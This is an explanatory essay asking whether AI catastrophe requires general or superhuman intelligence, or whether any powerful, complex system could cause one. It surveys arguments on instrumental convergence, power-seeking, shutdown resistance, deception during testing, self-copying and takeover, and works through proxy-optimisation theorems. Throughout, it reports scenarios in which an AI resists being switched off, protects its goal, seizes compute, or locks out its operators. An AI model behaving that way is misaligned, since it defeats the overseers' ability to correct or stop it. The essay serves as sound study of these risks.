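# Does AI risk require general or superhuman intelligence, or can any powerful and complex system cause it?

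## What does the question mean, and why does the answer matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought needed a human mind, such as translating a letter, driving a car or proving a theorem. Since the 1950s, some people who build and study it have worried that it could do very serious harm. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories did not specify what kind of AI they meant, and writers on the subject disagree about which kinds pose such a risk.

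Some people think AI can cause a catastrophe only if it is generally intelligent or smarter than people (the intelligence view). Others think any designed system that is powerful, complex and hard to interrupt can have destructive side effects, whether or not anyone would call it intelligent (the systems view). If they are right, a trading program or the control software of a power grid could already have such effects. People who hold the intelligence view agree that such software can break things and even kill people, but they don't think it can cause a catastrophe.

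The answer matters because policies that guard against superintelligence can worsen the ordinary risks of a powerful technology, and vice versa. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay that predicts AI will spread slowly and stay under human control, argues that if the danger is a superintelligence nobody can control, it makes sense to keep the most capable models in few hands, a policy it calls nonproliferation. But this concentrates the market, which worsens the ordinary risks. Spreading AI widely, for instance by releasing models openly, makes society more resilient to those risks but might also release the superintelligence. The institute's follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, adds that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. A few measures, such as transparency, help in either case.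 For other measures, the 2025 essay argues that a compromise is unlikely to work, so a government has to take some position on which danger it faces.

### The words in the question

Intelligence here means the ability to work out how to reach a goal, including in situations nobody has prepared for. A driver who finds the road closed and works out another way home is using it. General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across most kinds of cognitive task. An ordinary adult has it, and can both fill in a tax form and settle a quarrel between two children. A narrow system performs well in only one or a few domains, though it may outperform every human in them. Examples include a pocket calculator and a chess program that beats every grandmaster but cannot read.

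*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Superintelligence has no everyday example, but the closest familiar comparison is a chess grandmaster's advantage over a beginner, extended to science, business and persuasion.

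An agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, without someone directing each step. By this definition, a robot vacuum cleaner is a simple agent and a weather forecast isn't one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents separately on how autonomous they are, how much they affect the world, how complicated their goals are, and how general they are. The separation is useful here because much of the dispute is about whether autonomy and effect on the world can be dangerous without generality.

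Power is how much a system can change in the world, how fast and how irreversibly, given the access it has. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions, though both might run on identical software. They grade a system's power from 0 to 5 by combining the control it has within its environment with how much that environment matters to people. A system that can only observe gets 0 in any environment. A system with a few limited actions in the physical world gets 3, the same as a system with considerable control that has to work through human intermediaries. Full control of a physical environment gets 5, and one of their examples is a controller of critical infrastructure, which need not have general intelligence. The grades are rough, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel admit, but they show why power is a separate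 quantity from intelligence. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay goes further and argues that intelligence "is not the property at stake" and that power is.

In this debate, a system is complex if its parts can affect each other in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. Suppose a family plugs a new dishwasher into the same circuit as the freezer and goes on holiday with the dishwasher running. The breaker trips, and a week later the food has rotted, even though both machines worked as designed. Industrial systems have thousands of such connections. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accident" for the failures that follow when these systems also lack slack.

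A side effect is harm to something that people value but that a system's objective leaves out. For example, a navigation app that shortens journeys by sending lorries through a quiet village every morning causes noise that no one wanted and that its objective does not take into account.

### Three claims inside the intelligence view

People who say that only very advanced AI could be catastrophic often run three claims together.

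The explosion claim is that catastrophe requires an AI that repeatedly improves its own design, with each version improving the next, until it far surpasses people. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965 and named it an intelligence explosion. The superhuman claim is that the danger would begin once AI reached superintelligence, whether through an intelligence explosion or decades of ordinary research. The generality claim is that even an AI no cleverer than a capable adult could be enough if it had an adult's breadth, since whoever holds the software can run a million copies of it day and night.

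All three are claims about what catastrophe requires. Anyone who accepts the explosion claim has to accept the other two, because the explosion ends in superintelligence, which by Bostrom's definition includes breadth. The reverse does not hold, so a good argument that AI will improve gradually weakens the explosion claim but does not affect the generality claim. To refute all three, a critic has to show that a system without general intelligence could cause the catastrophe.

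Much of the writing on superintelligence is about whether it would be sufficient for disaster, but the intelligence view is that nothing less could cause one. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable. If so, it would be sufficient for disaster when its aims are bad for people. Critch and Krueger find this plausible but reject the claim that superintelligence is necessary. They write that AI could conceivably lead to human extinction "without ever achieving human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning ...", but they do not say how probable this is. They base their analysis instead on prepotent AI, meaning AI that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that humanity could not stop.

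### How large a harm?

Writers on each side also tend to have different disasters in mind. A local accident hurts the people near it, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. A global catastrophe does grave damage across much of the world, but humanity recovers. An example would be several continents losing electricity or payment systems for months. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.

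The systems view and the intelligence view can both be right, at different scales. At the local scale, the systems view is clearly correct, because machines with no intelligence have killed people for as long as machines have existed. At the existential scale, the intelligence view is stronger. When people notice something going wrong, they switch equipment off, move away, improvise and rebuild. To kill everyone, a process would have to overcome those responses in every country at once, and it is at least reasonable to suspect that only something able to anticipate them could do that.

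The cases in between are less clear. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which is sceptical of AI doom, accepts that one misbehaving agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause data loss on a catastrophic scale. Such an agent would need wide reach but would not have to be particularly intelligent. The essay recommends preventing such concentration of control.

Evidence from one scale does not necessarily apply at another. Critch and Krueger judged in 2020 that the AI systems then in use were too limited to pose any existential risk, even though self-driving cars already endangered individual lives. Some lessons from those cars might apply to stronger systems, but others might not, and engineers who relied on them could become falsely confident.

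### Turing and Wiener

Both views are older than most AI technology. Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, stated an early version of the intelligence view in 1951, in "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He expected that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. His argument depends entirely on their superior thinking, and he doesn't explain what they would want or how they would take control.

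The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he pointed out that machines can outdo people at tasks without being more intelligent, because they are faster and more precise. His evidence was a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Machines' speed worried him because a person may understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished, when criticism is useless.

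Wiener's best-known example is a bottle factory that its owner programs for maximum productivity. It fills the warehouses with bottles nobody will buy, and the owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory's objective was output, a proxy for what the owner cared about, which was presumably profit. The owner was also able to switch the factory off, but lacked the information to do so in time. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients with sound muscles fall over because they cannot sense where their limbs are.

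A real owner could look in the warehouse, but Wiener also gave a harder case, a learning machine in charge of launching nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real wars, so its designers would have to use war games. If the scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might earn a winning score at the cost of national survival. Such a catastrophe wouldn't require superhuman intelligence, but only because people had given the machine control of the weapons.

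But Wiener only partly held the systems view. He also thought that machines would come closer to dominating people as they worked at a "higher psychological level". He compared the problem to slavery, in which owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but a slave cannot be completely both.

### What each view leads one to expect

In their simplest forms, the two views lead to different expectations about how AI will go wrong, as they should if they differ in substance.

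| | Intelligence view | Systems view |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems are dangerous? | General or superhuman ones, even if their access is limited at first | Any that are powerful, complex and hard to interrupt, including narrow ones |
| Do small accidents give warning? | Not reliably: a capable system could behave well until it no longer had to | Usually: near misses and minor failures come first, though in unfamiliar combinations |
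| How does harm grow? | Slowly, then sharply once ability passes some threshold | With access, speed, scale and the number of connections |
| Do failures look purposeful? | Yes: they serve a consistent aim, and may include concealment | Often not: they look like malfunctions, or like an instruction taken too literally |
| Which safeguards work? | Getting the system's aims right before release, and limiting who can build it | Limited access, slack, automatic cut-outs and working means of interruption |

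The disagreement is sharpest in the row on warnings. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay imagines a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners shut it down and redesign it. Because organisations adopt technology in steps, over-literal systems fail like this long before anyone trusts them with something important. Someone who holds the intelligence view will answer that a system intelligent enough to understand the test would pass it. The essay acknowledges that leading AI models have already shown some deception, but treats this as an engineering problem that better testing can handle. Both sides therefore accept that models can deceive, and they disagree about whether detection will keep up.

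The row on purpose is less useful than it looks, because Wiener's factory always acts to produce bottles, and an observer might well call that purposeful. A better test is whether a failing system adapts when someone tries to stop it. The factory would not adapt, for example by hiding its stock figures from the owner.

Some writers don't fit neatly into one view. *AI as Normal Technology* shares the systems view's distrust of the word "intelligence" and recommends the same safeguards, but it describes catastrophic misalignment (disaster from a system pursuing aims nobody intended) as the most speculative of the risks it discusses.

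### Has AI already become general?

If catastrophe requires general intelligence, it would help to know whether AI has it. As of December 2026 there is no agreed answer, mostly because people mean different things by "general intelligence".

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt to define artificial general intelligence (AGI). It splits the standard psychological model of human abilities into ten domains worth 10% each, and sets the pass mark at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Those models are now old, but GPT-5's uneven scores show how much the total depends on the way the domains are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the same ten scores in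 a way that penalises weak domains, and GPT-5 drops to about 24%. With two domains scored at 100% and 0%, for example, the ordinary average is 50%, while the geometric mean (the square root of the two scores multiplied together) is zero. Neither method is wrong, and the choice between them depends on whether strength in one domain can make up for incapacity in another.

Other definitions give other answers. One common definition requires a single system that can do all economically valuable work, but which work is valuable changes, since automating a task makes it cheap and people turn to different work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that even the psychological definition does not settle whether a system counts if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

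Newer models' abilities are still uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study from November, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The same paper lists recent AI successes that include a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

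The exam probably makes models look worse than they usually are, because it includes only questions that at least one of five earlier models had already got wrong and where a failure would seem absurd. The fall from 97% to 86% needs no special explanation, since a model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent tries gets all four right about 89% of the time. Over a hundred such steps, with no chance to correct a mistake, it would succeed about 5% of the time.

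An AI that makes errors this often would struggle to carry out a long, secret plan. That should reassure someone who fears a scheming general intelligence, at least until models get better at catching their own errors. But for someone who worries about powerful systems of any kind, the errors are the hazard, and how much harm they do depends on what the model controls at the time.

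## Why might a catastrophe require general or superhuman intelligence?

The main argument that a catastrophe would require general or superhuman intelligence concerns an AI that competently pursues a goal its makers didn't intend. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call this the problem of power-seeking. They review reasons to think that AI systems might seek power, that they might get it, that this could lead to catastrophe, and that people might build and deploy such systems anyway. Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others, and the claims don't all require the AI to be equally intelligent.

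*The Problem* sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for two decades. MIRI counts a system's behaviour as goal-oriented if the system persistently changes the world in ways that produce a specific outcome, whether or not it has feelings or desires.

### Why almost any goal favours resources and survival

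In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a published conference talk, is a robot that values only playing chess. If its owner turns it off, it plays no more games. By its own standard almost nothing could be worse, so it will act to prevent that. It has a reason to break into other machines, because more computing power would improve its play. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because it would play no chess if someone reprogrammed it to play draughts.

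Suppose the robot expects to play 10,000 more games if it keeps running, and there is a 1% chance that its owner will turn it off tomorrow. Removing that risk gains the robot 100 games on average, so any precaution that means giving up fewer than 100 games is worth taking, even if nobody programmed the robot to fear death. But if the only available precaution means giving up 500 games, the robot does better to accept the risk.

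Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which his 2014 book *Superintelligence* made widely known. He argued that a few instrumental goals, meaning goals an agent pursues as a means to something else, help with almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping the final goal unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. He disliked calling these goals "drives" because an agent can have a reason to do something without a drive to do it, as most people do with filling in their tax returns.

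Even a modest goal could lead an agent to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there really were 32. It would stop only if checking meant giving up something it cared about. He also accepted that agents without easy ways to expand, or with rivals as strong as themselves, might not find it worthwhile to acquire more.

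There is some experimental support from narrow systems. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes how OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek in rooms with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, with no reward for touching the objects. The hiders learned to lock blocks together as barricades, and the seekers learned to get in with a ramp. The hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their own room. Carlsmith points out that OpenAI wasn't trying to discourage such behaviour, and probably set up the rooms to see whether tool use would appear.

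### What a chess program leaves out

Omohundro said his argument covered almost every sufficiently powerful AI system. Chess programs have beaten world champions since 1997, and none has resisted its owner's attempts to turn it off. MIRI uses Stockfish, the strongest of them, as an example of goal-oriented behaviour. It keeps trying to win and changes its plans as soon as an opponent blocks them. But it plans only over chess positions, so its plans cannot take its power switch into account.

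A robot will protect its power supply only if its knowledge is broad enough to include some model of itself, its owner and the switch, or if a designer has built the protection in. Bostrom made the related point that an agent becomes more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons as its intelligence increases. The hide-and-seek players competed for ramps because ramps were part of the only environment they had.

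The breadth of a system's abilities also affects what people can do after it fails. Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking agents with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't work against the people cleaning it up. In another of his examples, an AI runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. The other town may suffer badly, but the system doesn't try to keep engineers out, so they can find and correct the flaw. The harm such a system can do depends on the power it already has, and Carlsmith finds it hard to see why people would fail to contain it before it became an existential threat.

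Some hazards spread without planning anything, such as the pathogens and computer viruses that Carlsmith mentions. Adaptation doesn't require intelligence either, since bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. But evolution can respond only to drugs the bacteria have already encountered. An agent with a good model of the world could prepare for a countermeasure that nobody had tried yet, and people would then have little practice at stopping it before they had to succeed.

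### Would a more intelligent system know better?

A natural objection is that anything clever enough to outwit humanity would also be clever enough to see that it shouldn't. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a version of it in 2021. Häggström (2021) describes their argument and replies to it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

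Müller and Cannon think the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control, the word means general intelligence, which covers every kind of thinking, including ethics. The argument also relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, where the word means only skill at achieving goals. They argue that a system with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and would presumably drop a plan to kill everyone for the sake of paperclips.

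Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, replies that an agent can judge a new goal only by its present one. If a paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it will work out which choice leads to more paperclips, and in most situations it will keep its present goal. It could understand the sentence "killing all humans is bad" without having any reason to act on it. He concludes that the argument requires only skill at achieving goals.

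The reply depends on there being no moral facts that would motivate every sufficiently intelligent being, and Häggström admits that he can't settle that. Bostrom answers that even if such facts exist, a system could be excellent at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. This seems right, so the intelligence in the argument need not include moral understanding. It still has to be broad, because people could respond to a dangerous AI in many different ways, such as getting a court order or cutting its power.

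### The argument in its current form

The best-known recent version of this argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's central claim is that people will, by default, lose control of any superhuman AI they build.

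MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI is unlikely to stop improving at the human level. In about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. The paper also argues that such systems will pursue goals stubbornly, because finishing a long project takes a disposition to get around obstacles, and those obstacles include people who try to change the system's goal or turn it off. Developers can't reliably choose that goal. They train a system until it behaves well, but it may end up pursuing something that only coincided with good behaviour in training. Engineers usually fix such problems by trial and error, but they can't do that if the first serious error kills everyone.

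In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call an AI superhuman if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and finding out what is true, and "superintelligent" only if it vastly outstrips people. They write that superintelligence is "plausibly overkill" for human extinction, and the takeover story in their book starts with an AI only slightly smarter than people. MIRI writes that an AI's resistance to interference may be "only" a nuisance while it is less intelligent than humans, but becomes an enormous problem once it is smarter. Their position therefore falls between the generality claim and the superhuman claim.

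The harm they predict is a side effect in the same sense that Wiener's unsold bottles were. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if an AI doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Its intelligence is why nobody could stop it. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that a superintelligence might also remove people deliberately, because people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival to it.

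In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how an AI would defeat humanity. Adler's review of the book explains that they think some endpoints are easy to predict even when the path isn't. For example, an ice cube in a cup of water will melt, and Stockfish will beat you at chess. The chess comparison is less helpful than it looks, because people are sure about Stockfish only after an enormous number of games in which both sides began with the same pieces. There is no such record of contests between AI and humanity, and an AI would begin with whatever access people had given it. A review in Lawfare lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed among the questions the book leaves open.

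MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively. Carlsmith, who accepts much of the same argument, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% in 2021, and raised it to more than 10% a year later. Their estimates differ widely even though they agree on the outline of the argument, so the estimates probably depend mostly on something other than that outline.

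### Carlsmith's lower bar

Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to say exactly what a system would need in order to be dangerous in this way. He set three conditions:

- **Advanced capabilities.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as hacking, scientific research, persuasion or military strategy.
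- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model is good enough to show, with reasonable accuracy, what it would gain from having power over people and its surroundings.

A system could meet these conditions without general intelligence. One that hacked better than any human and met the other two conditions would qualify even if it couldn't write a decent essay or fold a shirt. The system also doesn't have to be a single program. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's job with one system that proposes plans, a second that predicts how much the plans would earn, a third that checks whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides up the work. Together these systems pursue the company's earnings, though none of them does so alone.

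He admits that the bar may be too low, because it includes some systems that "might not, on their own (or even in aggregate), be all that threatening". He chose to list what is necessary for danger rather than what is sufficient, and he doubts that any threshold of ability is both. He personally favours a much higher threshold, at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers.

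The third condition is also more demanding than it seems. Carlsmith's test is whether the system could predict, roughly as accurately as a person, what would happen if it got more computing power or resisted being switched off. That requires a fair understanding of offices, laws, electricity and human suspicion. So the dangerous system he describes needs more than very narrow knowledge, even if it does only a few things well. In 2021 he judged that AlphaGo and self-driving cars failed this test. He also noted that training a system on large amounts of internet text makes it hard to keep the system ignorant of its situation, and companies now train most of their leading models on such text.

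### Danger without an explosion

In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), the machine-learning researcher Viktoriya Krakovna wrote that she would expect general AI to pose an existential risk even if she knew that an intelligence explosion was impossible, though she considered one fairly likely. She thinks some critics are mistaken to dismiss the whole argument for AI risk because they find an explosion far-fetched.

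She gave six reasons. Companies and governments have incentives to build the most powerful systems they can, as fast as they can. More resources would help a system pursue almost any goal. Instructions have unintended consequences. Human values are hard to write down. A system that understood them perfectly might still not adopt them, just as people understand what evolution selected them for and eat sweets anyway. Finally, a general AI with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of computers and might then be impossible to shut down. Slow progress wouldn't necessarily help, because governments can take years to respond.

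This is a good answer to people who attack only the explosion claim. But several of her reasons don't depend on generality either. Her example of an unintended consequence is a program that was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but instead built a makeshift radio that picked up a signal from nearby computers. On containment, she notes that computer viruses are already a serious problem. She thinks generality would probably make the consequences far worse.

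In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky supports the generality claim by arguing that AIs individually no better than people could quickly come to rival human civilisation in total numbers and resources. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. If that would be worrying, a population of AIs without bodies should be too.

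### Grace's list of gaps

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote the most thorough list of objections, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She first doubts that useful AI systems must pursue goals in the dangerous way. She imagines a house-tidying robot that runs on a huge number of "if this, then do that" reflexes. It tidies reliably but never searches for new ways to keep the house tidy, so a takeover would serve no purpose for it. Customers might prefer this robot, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in surprising ways.

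MIRI's argument about long projects is the best reply. Reflexes fail when something unexpected happens, and the leading companies are openly trying to build systems that cope with the unexpected. That shows demand for persistence, but not how much persistence is dangerous. A chess player who cares only about winning the current timed game has no reason to spend that time saving up for better lessons. Likewise, a system could work persistently on a task for a week without having any goals for the week after.

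Grace also denies that people dominate the planet because of individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's power comes from knowledge and cooperation that built up over many lives. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the twentieth century's great mathematicians. So there is little reason to expect that one AI somewhat smarter than a person could invent better weapons than a whole society.

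This is a strong objection to the idea of a single, brilliant AI, but it is much weaker against Karnofsky's large population of AIs, which would be a society of its own. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. But she points out that they might lack things that matter just as much, such as money, legal rights and trust.

Grace has goals, including "some good romance", and taking over the universe would in principle help with all of them. She doesn't attempt it because it would take an absurd amount of effort. Carlsmith answers that the effort required depends on ability. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Similarly, a more capable chess robot can take the same precaution while giving up fewer games. This is probably the best reason to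 think that ability matters a great deal, though nobody knows how easy taking over would have to become before a system attempted it.

Grace's last objection is that the argument proves too much, because most of it also applies to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from human welfare, seek power, and can do things no individual could. They cause problems, but few people expect them to end humanity. Carlsmith replies that corporations depend on human abilities and values in ways that a fully non-human organisation would not. An employee can refuse an order or call a journalist. If this dependence on people is what makes corporations tolerable, then an AI's independence from people matters at least as much as its intelligence. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

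### What extinction would take

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a magazine article by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, says that when one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the climate or habitat. The article argues that AI can't currently do any of these on its own. People supply its chips and electricity, it has no means of hunting anyone, and its effect on the climate depends on what people decide to build.

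An AI that wanted to do without humanity would first need fully automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Each stage of that automation would give people a chance to notice and intervene. Until the automation was complete, a superintelligence would presumably see that it depended on people and try to keep them alive.

The supply chain is a real obstacle that accounts of a rapid takeover tend to overlook. But an AI that depends on it has a reason to wait, and companies have their own reasons to automate mines and factories. The checkpoints work only if people recognize them and are willing to stop. Richards and colleagues consider that an AI might manipulate people into building what it needed, but their remedy is the kind of training and software people already use against online scams. That seems weak protection against an AI assumed to be better than people at almost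 every cognitive task.

Two of their other points support the systems view more than the sceptics' view. They argue that intelligence is not what causes extinctions, and cite the Late Devonian, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species. If so, something with no intelligence contributed to a mass extinction, although slowly and at a time when no living thing could understand what was happening. They also think AI is more likely to cause mass death through flawed, not very intelligent systems, such as ones that control nuclear weapons. A superintelligence might spare people because it needed their power stations, but a faulty launch program would not take that need into account.

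### Intelligence or power?

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the debate should be about power instead of intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another tool that makes people more powerful. Since a system's ability is separate from its power, developers can make it more capable while restricting its power.

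Power causes the damage, but the best argument that intelligence matters is that it can be a way of getting power. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include hacking into computers, obtaining money, making back-up copies and persuading people to act on the system's behalf. An AI that was good at these could gain access that nobody had granted it. Even the financial adviser that can only recommend trades has some influence over the person who reads its recommendations.

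Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between intelligence and power works well for any system that stays within the access its owners gave it. The two are harder to separate when a system can extend its own access, and restrictions on that access then work only to the extent that the owners can enforce them.

### How much intelligence each step needs

An intelligence explosion is not necessary for any step of the argument. It would only make some of them happen faster.

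An AI needs very little capability to seek resources. The hide-and-seek players did it with simple goals in a simulated room. Staying switched on can take even less capability if a designer builds it in, and ordinary server software restarts itself when it stops. An AI with planning ability and the right access could work against its operators within one domain, for example by locking them out of a network it was meant to keep running. Planning ability and access are also enough to cause mass death if people have put the system in charge of weapons.

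A system needs generality when people respond to it in ways its designers never prepared it for. They may cut a cable, pass a law, or send someone to break the hardware, and a system that understands only its own network can't plan for all of these. It needs broad knowledge of the world, roughly what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, though it needn't be good at every task.

A single AI system starting from a weak position would need superhuman ability to overcome humanity, because it would have to make up for everything people have that it lacks. A very large number of human-level AIs might be able to do so together, particularly if they already ran much of the economy. In either case, the AIs would also need machines that could keep power stations and chip factories running without people. More intelligence could help get those machines built, but it wouldn't remove the need for them.

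## How can optimisation cause harm without general intelligence?

A program can harm people as a by-product of optimising, which means searching the available options for the one with the highest score. Even a spreadsheet can do this, and the program may not need any information about people, not even that they exist. An AI would need a good deal of information about people to outwit them deliberately.

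The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a system's objective depends on only some of the world's variables, the system will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result very bad. For example, a delivery company's planning software might score routes only on time and fuel. Drivers' breaks don't appear in the score, so the best-scoring plan has no breaks. The software can produce that plan without understanding anything about drivers.

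Russell was right to write "often", because some objectives, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees, seem to call for nothing extreme. But a moderate target like this is safe mainly when the system has few ways to act. Suppose a thermostat's score is minus the square of the distance from 20 degrees. Its average score is then −(average temperature − 20)² − variance, where the variance measures how much the temperature swings. Once the average is right, only smaller swings can improve the score, and the best score requires no variation at all. This does no harm in an ordinary thermostat, which can only turn a boiler on and off, but a system that could also lock the windows and keep visitors out would score better if it did.

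### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalised this idea in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes that people value, s = (s₁, …, s_L). People's true utility, U(s), rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ.

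The designers give a machine a proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes and omits at least one. The machine then changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, until the proxy reaches its maximum. If the proxy has no maximum, the machine keeps raising it without limit. The model doesn't assume anything about how the machine does this.

Their example is a site that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers use revenue plus engagement quality as the proxy.

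Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the site starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each. This uses up all the attention, since 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100. If the machine raises revenue and engagement quality equally and takes the attention equally from the other two, the site goes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
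|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but true utility rises only until all four attributes are equal, then falls below its starting value. Much of the damage comes in the last 1% of the proxy's growth, from 14 to 14.14, which uses up all the remaining diversity and well-being and lowers true utility from 16 to 14.1. A manager who watched only the proxy would see its growth slowing and might well ask for more optimisation.

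Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 applies to any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes. If the machine's changes settle on a final state s*, then every attribute k that the proxy omits ends up at its minimum value, bₖ (that is, s*ₖ = bₖ).

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an omitted attribute, such as diversity, were still above its floor in the final state. The machine could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes, such as revenue. This would raise the proxy, so the supposed final state can't have maximised it.

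Ending at the floor isn't necessarily a disaster, since the floor might be comfortable. Theorem 2, which concerns how bad things can get, requires that for every level of utility u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. Loosely, this means that a big enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. This condition holds if and only if, for any level u, any such proxy and any omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that, if the floor bₖ is below B, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or lower. So under this condition, optimising a proxy can lead to an outcome at least as bad as any someone names, provided that the floor under one omitted attribute is low enough.

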